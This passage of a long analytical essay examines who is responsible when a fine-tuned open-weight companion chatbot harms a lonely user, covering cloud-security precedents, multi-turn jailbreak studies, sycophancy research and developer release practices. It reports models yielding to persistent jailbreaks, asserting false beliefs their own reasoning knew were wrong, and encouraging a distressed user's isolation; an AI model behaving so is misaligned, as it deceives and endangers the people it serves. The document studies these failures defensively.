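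Salesforce and Salesloft cut off Drift's access and, according to Çelebi's *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (2025), removed the application from the marketplace. These steps dealt only with Drift, but Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) also describes several intrusions with stolen tokens for Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce. It found that attackers abused a trusted third party in 21% of the cloud incidents that Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. In the open-model case, the equivalent third party is the outside group that fine-tuned Wren's model for role-play. That group has no agreement with either the developer or the eight-person company.

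### Were the customers at fault?

In 2019 the research firm Gartner predicted that, through 2025, customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures. Seven well-known incidents are useful for working out what "at fault" means. They can't test the 99% figure, because there are so few of them and several became well known because people disputed who was to blame.

| Incident | Where the failure lay | Time until the provider acted for customers generally |
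|---|---|---|
| Public buckets (2017) | Customer's side | About six years, for new buckets |
| Capital One (2019) | Customer's side | About four years, for new types of machine |
| Power Apps (2021) | Customer's side | About two months from UpGuard's report, for new portals |
| OMIGOD (2021) | Provider's program on the customer's machine | About two weeks, for most cloud agents |
| Exchange Online (2023) | Provider's side | Days for the key, under a year for the logs |
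| Snowflake (2024) | Customer's side | About two and a half years, on the planned timetable |
| Salesloft Drift (2025) | Third party | Under three weeks, by cutting off the app |

If fault just means that the failure was in the customer's share of the duties, the prediction isn't absurd. Four of these seven failures were, and broader figures also give the prediction some support. Google Cloud reported that the attacks it saw on its customers in late 2025 did not involve breaches of its core infrastructure. Mandiant found that attackers had exploited identity problems, such as stolen passwords, in 83% of the cloud incidents it handled. But that 83% seems to include the thefts of Drift tokens, which shows how easily a third party's failure can be counted as the customer's.

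Fault normally also means that the customer could reasonably have prevented the failure. In all four cases on the customer's side, the provider later found a way to prevent the same mistake, or make it much less likely, for many customers at once. This doesn't prove that the provider was at fault earlier, since people learn from accidents. Capital One was a large bank, and its regulator found that it hadn't assessed the risks properly. Snowflake customers who required a second login step were protected against stolen passwords. The case for blaming customers is weakest for Power Apps, because Microsoft's own staff had left their portals open too.

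The design of a service probably also affects how often its customers make mistakes. The security company Intruder (2026) compared six categories of misconfiguration across the major clouds and found that AWS had the highest rate in five and Google Cloud the lowest in four. This is only modest evidence, because the clouds may attract different kinds of customer and Intruder sells security products. Still, if customer carelessness were the only cause, we would have no particular reason to expect the rates to vary by provider in this way.

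Giving a single percentage also assumes that each failure has one culprit. The Capital One breach would probably have been prevented if either Capital One had configured its firewall correctly or Amazon had made the metadata service harder to exploit. Trent (2026), in *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model*, accepts that customers are responsible for their configuration, but argues that defaults and complexity make secure settings hard to find even for competent teams. When something goes wrong, the provider can point to the shared responsibility chart, while the customer pays for the repairs and deals with the regulator. Trent adds that providers have a commercial reason to prefer fast growth and easy set-up.

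Some of the delays had a less cynical reason. Safer defaults can break software that customers already depend on. AWS kept the old metadata service for customers whose tools needed it, and Snowflake gave its customers more time for much the same reason. The disruption is a real concern, but avoiding it tends to mean that long-standing customers get safer defaults last, even though they are the most likely to have old, unsafe settings.

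### Google's "shared fate"

Google Cloud's response to these disputes is an approach it calls shared fate, in which the provider treats a customer's breach as partly its own problem and helps the customer avoid one. The approach includes safer default settings, secure configurations that customers can copy, and a programme through which customers can share evidence of their security with insurers and buy cover. The name somewhat overstates what Google shares, because customers keep their existing duties and insurers pay the claims.

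It is hard to tell how well this works. Google Cloud reported that weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of break-ins on its platform in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, while the share caused by misconfigurations fell from 29.4% to 21%. The company suggested that its secure defaults might have blocked the easier ways to break in.

But these are shares of a total, and the share of break-ins through flawed third-party software rose from 2.9% to 44.5% over the same period. Even if the number of every other kind of break-in had stayed constant, that increase would have reduced the share for weak credentials to about 27%, almost exactly what Google Cloud reported, and the share for misconfigurations to about 17%, which is lower than the reported figure. So the figures are compatible with the defaults having made no difference.

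The incidents are better evidence for the approach. A safer default would have closed most of the exposed Power Apps feeds, and a compulsory second login step would have made the stolen Snowflake passwords far less useful. Neither measure would have stopped an attacker who had Microsoft's signing key or Drift's tokens.

Shared fate also depends on the provider having something to lose. Google keeps running its service, and customers who suffer a breach may leave. The developer of Wren's model has much less at stake. The eight-person company pays the developer nothing, and if Wren harms Dan, the developer may never hear about it. The developer could still release the weights with a guardrail and sample code that turns the guardrail on by default, but it would have to do that work in advance for companies it may never deal with.

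## How open models behave over long conversations

A developer can protect users like Dan only before release, so it needs to know by then how its model behaves in long conversations. Many safety tests don't measure this, because they send the model one message and score one reply. Researchers built several tests with longer conversations in 2025 and 2026. Open models do badly on most of these tests, but so do many closed models, and the scores depend heavily on how each test works.

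### How researchers test a conversation

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A multi-turn test needs somebody to play the user for several turns and somebody to judge the replies.

The simplest simulated user follows a script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a test with 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion gradually escalates. A script makes models easy to compare, but the user can't react to anything the model says. Other tests have a second language model play the user, which can change the result a lot. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a simulated user insist on a false belief. DeepSeek V4 Pro asserted the belief within five turns in 50% of conversations, compared with 20% when the user followed an older test's script. Researchers can also replay a real person's chat log and have the model being tested write the next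 reply. The messages are genuine, but the person wrote them to a different model.

The judge is usually a language model too. Tang and colleagues checked theirs against a human annotator, who agreed with it on 88% of 100 sampled replies. Human experts aren't always more reliable. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, clinicians graded the last reply in each conversation and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they labelled every turn of the same conversations, agreement fell to about 0.03, so the paper withdrew its attempt to measure decline from turn to turn. Models did score lower on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones (0.685 against 0.742), but that may be because the multi-turn tasks were harder.

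Failure rates also depend on whether the judge scores each reply or the whole conversation. Suppose a model has a constant 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply at each turn. It would fail 5% of the time at both the first and tenth turns, but about 40% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. Only the reply-by-reply score can show whether a model deteriorates, but the whole-conversation score may matter more to a user who could be hurt by one bad answer. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports several whole-conversation measures, including scores for the worst and final turns.

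### Cisco's test of eight open models

The most detailed comparison of open models under attack is *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), from the networking and security company Cisco. The researchers sent each of eight models 1,024 single prompts designed to get a forbidden reply. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pursue 96 harmful goals in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, changing its approach as the target replied. They counted each conversation as one attack, which succeeded if the attacker reached its goal. The average attack success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations.

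| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Part of this gap may come from the attacker having more chances. If each attempt independently had a 13.11% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed about 63% of the time, which is very close to the multi-turn average. The calculation is crude and fits the individual models poorly (it predicts 69% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen). But it means that the averages alone don't show that models weaken as a conversation goes on, though they do show that somebody who keeps trying will usually succeed with five of the eight models.

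There are other reasons for caution. Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, as both attacker and judge, and they warn that the results may include false positives and negatives. Cisco also sells the kind of guardrails that the paper recommends buying. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it gave the company a commercial reason to publish alarming ones.

Gemma's result is the hardest to interpret. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety training, but this Gemma has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the others. A model that small may fail to keep track of a long conversation, or may be unable to produce what the attacker wants. Single-prompt attacks also succeeded against it more often than against four of the other models, which is odd if its training was unusually good. Testing larger Gemma models would help distinguish between the two explanations,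 and the paper lists comparisons of different sizes within a family as future work.

Closed models have this problem too. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them in *Proprietary Problems* and found multi-turn attack success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time in single turns and 73.35% over several, while three Amazon models resisted attacks better over several turns than in one. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2025 rates, because Conley and Chang counted individual attacks, and each conversation contained about five.

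### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer open models still become less safe when a user keeps pressing them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a safety classifier scored every reply. The rate of safe replies fell from 85% to 100% on the first reply to between 38% and 61% by the sixth, and between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first. Gemma 4, the newest of the three, had the lowest result.

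The classifier scored each reply separately, so extra chances to fail can't explain this decline. But the simulated user continued after the model had given in, so some later failures are probably continuations of earlier ones. Two requests are too few to show how common the problem is.

Results are better when users aren't trying to elicit harmful answers. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety test, older or smaller open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B got worse over the conversation on most measures. Their emotional support and boundary-setting often declined more than the safety of their content. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed nearly level on several measures. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed for some new open models in ordinary conversations, but there is little sign that it has narrowed when a user persists with a harmful request.

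### Growing agreement with ordinary users

One risk for users like Dan, who isn't trying to get anything forbidden from Wren, is that the model's replies increasingly match what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

In a test by Tang and colleagues, a well-meaning but mistaken simulated user asks a question that assumes something false, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them, and argues when the model corrects it. The researchers counted a collapse only when the model asserted the false belief in its own voice. Across 100 such questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate rose from 50% within five turns to 92% within 25. On another 100 questions built on stereotypes, it rose from 30% to 55%. The three closed models ended between 65% and 97% on the false facts and between 20% and 62% on the stereotypes, so DeepSeek's final rates were within both ranges.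 Emotional appeals were the most effective kind of pressure, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used natural conversations to test whether models become more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave those histories to five models, asked for advice on personal disputes, and checked whether the replies ever suggested that the user was in the wrong. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Scout was 25% more agreeable when given a student's history. It was 15% more agreeable even when given synthetic conversations unrelated to any student, so information about the user can't fully explain the increase. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

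Companion apps often keep a memory of the user as well. Jain and colleagues found that a short profile distilled from a student's history made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable but had no significant effect on Llama. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems, which save snippets of old conversations and insert them into new ones, may increase sycophancy. So the feature that lets Wren remember Dan's sister may also make Wren more likely to take his side against her.

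Agreeing with users can be dangerous when the subject is medical. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports a medical sycophancy rate of 2% to 3% in single exchanges and 6% to 9% over several turns. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers one at a time. Models that at first declined to choose an answer switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. They seem to have switched because an answer was suggested, whether or not it was right.

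Answers can get worse even without pressure. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and every model it tested scored lower after the first turn. The Llama model's score fell at each turn, to 38.8 out of 100 by the fifth follow-up.

### Replies to people in distress

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that the safeguards in ChatGPT, its own closed model, were sometimes less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

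OpenAI could work on this because it runs both the model and the app. It later said that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then announced a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI presumably used a harder test for the second figure, because a 95% rate can't rise by 50%. It gave no starting rate, so the improvement is hard to judge.

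*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote the next reply in 589 conversation excerpts. The open-weight Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic of the models tested and seldom encouraged delusions. But it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5% of the replies where the researchers looked for this, compared with 63% for the closed GPT-5.4. A much larger Qwen3.5 model was considerably more sycophantic and encouraged delusions more often. A company that compared the two Qwen models on a single score could easily choose the wrong one.

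Moore and colleagues also found that putting 350 more messages from the same conversation before the ones being tested raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. They showed these effects for GPT-5.4, so the size of the effect in open models is unknown.

A longer conversation can also help a model by giving it more evidence that something is wrong. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user sliding towards psychosis. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the messages as ordinary until day 21, when it suddenly recognised the problem. DeepSeek-V3, the only open-weight model in the study, never recognised it and mentioned professional help only once, on day 3. Three closed models never recognised the problem either, and two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised it but never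 suggested that the user step away from the chatbot. With only one conversation per model, the study can't show how typical these results are.

Replies that sound kind can also do harm. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) ran 150 mental-health conversations of up to 20 rounds with DeepSeek's chat model and two closed models. It describes support gradually turning into excessive reassurance and an implied promise to take responsibility for the user. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies closely resembles Dan's story. A simulated user told Qwen 3 32B, which had not been instructed to act as a companion, about a trauma, withdrew from other people, and finally said they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and didn't suggest that the user talk to somebody.

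### Proposed causes

Knowing why this happens would help, because the parties can change different things. Only a developer or fine-tuner can retrain the model, for instance, while the company behind Wren decides how much history the model reads.

Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models drift because their attention to instructions fades. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that their experiment had copies of Llama 2 70B, now an old model, talk to each other. But Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt in their drift experiments, and the models still moved away from the assistant role. Fading attention to instructions may worsen the drift in a product like Wren, but it can't be the only cause.

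Lu and colleagues attribute the shift to training that ties a model only loosely to its assistant role. To test this, they stopped the model's internal activity from moving too far from the assistant end. Harmful replies to one set of attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on four other tests. In replays of the distressed conversations with the same limit in place, Qwen and Llama encouraged the user to seek other people's company. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the harm. However, the user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, so the shift may largely be a response to the user raising more emotional subjects rather than the model drifting by itself.

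The model's own earlier replies may matter too, since they are part of its input at every turn. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, the simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversation went on, yet the replies became less safe. This suggests that the history has an effect, although a mild message can still serve a harmful aim. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of bad behaviour already in it. Even after they controlled for earlier replies of the same kind, another 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, so the model's copying of its past replies doesn't fully explain the decline.

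Training may also have taught models to please people. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. When DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on a factual question, its reasoning still contained the correct fact 83% of the time. In the traffic-light conversation, the reasoning even described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, which the reply left out. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces a reply, but it's hard to argue that the model no longer had the answer. The researchers suggest that models resist stereotypes better than false facts because safety training penalises stereotypes directly, while nothing comparable trains a model to maintain a fact when somebody keeps arguing.

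### What passing a single-turn test is worth

Single-turn tests are still useful. A model that fails one has an obvious problem, and in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models that scored well on single questions also tended to score well in conversations. But the rankings differed enough to affect which model a buyer might choose. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single questions and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

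A buyer learns much less from a model passing a safety test than from it failing one. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was fine and a later one broke a requirement. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed all of these failures.

Combining single-turn and multi-turn test results into one score can hide a model's weakness in long conversations. Cisco's public leaderboard, which Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe, weights the two equally. By that formula, Qwen3-32B's 2025 results would earn about 51 out of 100, which the leaderboard labels "fair", even though attackers succeeded in 86% of multi-turn conversations.

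These studies didn't test a role-play model with Wren's persona and weeks of stored history, so even a good multi-turn score for the original model might not carry over to the eight-person company's role-play version. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), models specialised for medicine became markedly less safe within three turns, while commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5 held steady. When the company retests Wren, the test therefore has to run for many turns and include as much of the conversation as the app sends to the model.

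## What the model developer can do before and after release

If Wren fails a fifty-turn test, part of the cause may be training done before the eight-person company existed. The case for having the developer deal with the problem before anyone downloads the model rests on three largely true claims: the developer's work reaches every copy, only the developer controls the original training, and nobody can undo a release. These claims support a narrower duty than they first seem to.

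### The case for acting upstream

If a developer trains its model to notice when a user is withdrawing from other people, every company that downloads the model can benefit. Otherwise each small company has to solve the same problem itself. But Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, a flaw in one of those models can cause failures in many products at once.

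But people modify their copies of a model after downloading them. Wren runs on a version that the role-play group retrained, which may have undone some of the developer's training. Different products also need different behaviour. A novelist might want a possessive character who tells the hero to drop his friends, but the same line would be harmful coming from Wren. The developer has to choose one default for both.

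The claim about control of the original training is almost literally true. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did release the data and training code for its national model, but an eight-person company could hardly afford to repeat training on that scale. The developer doesn't control the conversation, though, because the company writes Wren's system prompt and supplies the chat history. Jain and colleagues found that chat history can itself make a model more agreeable.

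*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". That is a very good reason for caution about a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because one copy in the wrong hands might be enough. In Dan's case, by contrast, the company can take Wren offline tonight, which would stop any further harm from Wren. For conversational safety, being unable to undo a release matters mainly because every company using the model would have to notice the fault and act separately.

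The developer has a strong duty to do what only it can do, or what it can do far more cheaply than everyone downstream. But this doesn't mean the developer should answer for everything Wren says.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

The best evidence that a safeguard can survive release comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of training data by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. It tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge even if someone later tried to add it through further training.

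The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model. For the others, they flagged every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect terms. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 10% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

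The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones scored about the same as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models substantially resisted this through all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous subjects.

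However, the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers included it in the input. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages beat every defence they tried. The models were also small, and the researchers gave them no chat training because they tested only single questions.

### Does filtering help in a long conversation?

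Filtering training data helps with some multi-turn jailbreaks. If a model never learned how to grow a pathogen, a user who spends fifty messages pressing it for instructions will get little from it. Filtering would do much less to stop a con artist who wants a phone script, because the script relies on ordinary persuasive language rather than rare facts that a developer can remove.

Filtering the training data does almost nothing to help Dan. Wren needed no specialist knowledge to ask him to stay up with her, and removing knowledge from a model doesn't teach it to handle a distressed user over fifty messages. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which filtering toxic and harmful text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies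 such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They admit this is speculation, but it fits the results so far.

The two earlier studies suggested that a model may need to have read about bad behaviour to avoid it. If so, a developer that removed every account of suicidal despair or controlling relationships from the training data might make its model worse at recognising them.

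A safeguard against biological misuse may also be harder to reverse than one against clinginess. The biology dataset and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, so an attacker may struggle to find good material for fine-tuning, whereas anyone who wants to make a model clingy can find romantic dialogue for free.

### Safety training and guard models

Safety training is a much more direct way to help Dan. After a model has learned from ordinary text, its developer trains it further on examples or ratings of good replies. This training could include fifty-message conversations with a lonely user, in which a good reply is warm but also asks about his sister.

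This training is easy to undo. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering fail within minutes, after a few dozen training examples. Tse and colleagues add that some methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

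Those results matter most when someone sets out to remove safeguards. The role-play group did not, though well-meant fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. A company that builds on the developer's own chat version without retraining it keeps whatever protection the safety training provides. Safety training is therefore more useful for ordinary products like Wren than its poor record against attackers suggests.

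Much the same is true when the developer publishes its weights with a guard model, which is an AI model that acts as a filter. A terrorist would leave the filter out, but the UK AI Security Institute considers such filters useful for preventing accidental harm and for builders to include in their products. The eight people selling Wren have no reason to leave the filter out unless it is slow or expensive, or interrupts too many harmless chats.

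### Testing and staging a release

Before release, a developer also needs to consider what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers did this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they most feared misuse. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high biological risk.

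OpenAI went ahead with the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have since appeared. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. With no shared standard, each developer decides for itself what is safe enough to publish.

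DeepSeek published a summary of how it decides whether to release a model's weights on 3 December 2026, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The weights don't include the guardrails on DeepSeek's own service, so before opening any model, the company tests it without them. It then compares the model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

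DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the best open model in an area once it passes the usual safety evaluations. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis and approval from an internal committee. If it reaches the level of the best models, open or closed, DeepSeek can publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

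None of the four areas really covers a lonely user whose companion agrees with him too much. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but Liu describes it as a model changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The procedure is still worth borrowing. The company behind Wren will run the model without DeepSeek's guardrails, so testing long conversations without them would be much more informative than testing DeepSeek's own app.

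Tse and colleagues offer a fuller plan in the framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models in full, should restrict access to yellow models or release them in stages, and should hold back red ones.

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Z.AI was concerned that people could use the model's abilities for harm as well as good, so it first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account comes from Z.AI's own statement from August 2026.

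Z.AI was worried about security, but the API stage could serve conversational safety just as well. During that stage, the developer can still see how the model is used and control it, as it could with a closed model. A six-week API stage would be long enough to include a case like Dan's. Users would lose some privacy, and the developer would have to look for slow changes in conversations as well as attacks.

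The framework is less helpful on who is responsible for Wren. It treats responsibility as unsettled when somebody modifies an open model for harmful purposes after release. As a developer, Z.AI could hardly judge that neutrally. Wren's case is even harder because the role-play group didn't mean any harm.

### Why fixes reach only those who install them

Suppose the developer discovers in March that its model tends to encourage isolation after about forty messages, and publishes corrected weights on a website in May. No software on the company's rented servers checks for the new weights, and the company may never hear about them.

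The fix also depends on the role-play group, which may have lost interest by then. Even if the group updates its version, the company may find in testing that people spend less time with the corrected Wren, which would give it a reason to put off the update, since it sells companionship.

A smaller fix would be easier to install. The developer could publish an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to the existing weights, but an adapter made for the original model might not work on the role-play version. Another option is to limit the model's internal activity while it runs, as Lu and colleagues did, which leaves the weights unchanged. But the company would probably have to work out the right limit for its own version, which would be hard for eight people who have never trained a model.

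The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can stop offering a harmful model and replace it with a safer one. This doesn't change existing copies, but it slows the spread of the old model and may lead people to stop using it sooner. The replacement may help most with products that haven't been built yet.

### What developers tell builders

Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 puts the companies that build on the model "in the driver seat" to tailor safety to their own products. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card warns more bluntly that those companies may need extra safeguards.

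Meta's phrase is fair up to a point, since the company behind Wren chooses nearly everything about her. But the model developer should still give that company documentation and warn it of any safety faults found after release. Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta in 2025 for releasing its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They also note that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages open-weight developers to focus on putting safeguards in place before release, documenting their models clearly, and telling downstream users about risks, because models are so hard to monitor afterwards.

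### Duties a developer can carry out

A developer can do a lot for Dan without seeing his messages. It should start with test conversations that run for at least fifty turns and include a user in distress. It can easily predict that people will build companions, so it should test the model with a companion's system prompt as well as in its plain assistant form. It could also adapt OpenAI's method by fine-tuning a copy of the model on ordinary role-play text and checking how much of the safety training remains. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the model's training data, training methods or design change materially.

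Tests will need to get longer as models become able to process more text at once. On 4 December 2026, TechNode listed Alibaba's release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, an open model that can process a million tokens at once. All six weeks of Dan's conversations would probably fit within that limit, and a ten-turn test would use a tiny part of it.

The developer should then publish the model's failures turn by turn. If the model suggested outside help in most conversations at the fifth message and hardly any at the fiftieth, a company building a chatbot on it needs that information much more than an overall safety score. It also helps to know where testing stopped. Details of a working jailbreak could help attackers, so the developer might describe those only in outline. It has much less reason to withhold details of how a model agrees too readily with lonely people.

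Safe defaults are probably the cheapest of these measures. A small company is likely to start from the developer's sample code. That code could run the guard model on the recent conversation as well as the latest message, and include a system prompt telling a companion character to encourage the user's other relationships. The company would then have to choose to remove these safeguards. Many organisations keep defaults they have never noticed, as the exposed Power Apps portals showed.

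When a fault turns up after release, the developer should issue a security notice, as software makers do. The notice should name the affected versions and offer a stopgap that builders can apply the same day, such as a change to the system prompt, because corrected weights may take months to reach them. It is harder to get the notice to builders downstream of the role-play group. Sites such as Hugging Face could forward it to everyone who publishes or downloads a version derived from the faulty model. Tse and colleagues describe ways to identify a version's base model, which would help when its publisher hasn't named it, although people can defeat these techniques with some effort. Somebody at the eight-person company would still have to read the notice and change Wren's instructions.

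## What fine-tuners change and what they take on

The role-play group was the last party to change the model's weights before the eight-person company downloaded them. The developer had tested a different version, and the company only wrote instructions for the one it found. Whether the group is therefore responsible for everything the model does depends on what the group's training did to the model and whether the group could have noticed.

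### Four ways to change a released model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. The role-play group might collect a few thousand conversations in which a character stays in role, then run a program that adjusts the weights until the model's replies look more like those. Many of the weights that help the model write a love scene also help it respond safely, for example by suggesting that a user ring his sister, so training meant to improve one ability can weaken the other.

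An adapter is a cheaper way to get a similar result. It is a small file of changes, though it can still have a large effect on how the model behaves. Because the original weights stay the same, anyone who has the adapter can switch it off and compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

Merging combines the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same model, for instance by averaging them, and needs no new training examples. Merging a version that is good at role-play with one that writes good Spanish may produce a model with both skills. The merged model may also be less cautious than either original, because neither fine-tuner trained or tested that combination.

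Quantisation rounds the weights so the model takes up less memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at four bits, which may determine whether a small company can afford to run it. Each rounding error is tiny, but together they can change the model's reply when it was about equally likely to give a different one. People tend to think of quantisation as compression, so they may see no reason to repeat the safety tests. Tse and colleagues list merging and quantisation among the changes that developers should test their safeguards against before release.

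### What training for role-play and warmth does

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Researchers were still trying to explain the effect in autumn 2026, in *When Safety Routing Breaks* and *Safety Offset Learning*. Earlier work cited in *Safety Offset Learning* found that the effect depends on which harmless examples are used, so two fine-tuners with equally harmless data may get quite different results.

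Training a model for role-play can make it much less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compared 95 role-specific models before and after fine-tuning and found that their average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while their average safety score fell from 98.46 to 74.78. The risk varied with the character's traits, so testing a model as a cheerful librarian may reveal little about how it behaves as a jealous lover. The paper also proposes a training method that scores each example for its effect on both role-play and safety, and reports that this improves role-play while limiting the loss of safety. Fine-tuners can therefore partly control how much safety they give up.

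The closest study to Dan's case is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They fine-tuned four open-weight models and GPT-4o on these conversations, then asked each model questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

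On average, the versions trained to be warm gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief and nearly 12 when the user sounded sad. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the published study, gives an example in which most models say that coughing can't prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

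To check whether any fine-tuning would have done this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, which is good evidence that the warmth itself caused the errors.

The study used single questions, so it can't show what happens to a warm model over six weeks, and there is less evidence about that. The medical models in JMedEthicBench became less safe within three turns, but they were trained on medicine rather than companionship. Since a long chat history can make even an ordinary model more agreeable, it would be surprising if warmth training made Wren better at disagreeing with Dan.

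### Does whoever changes a model own its behaviour?

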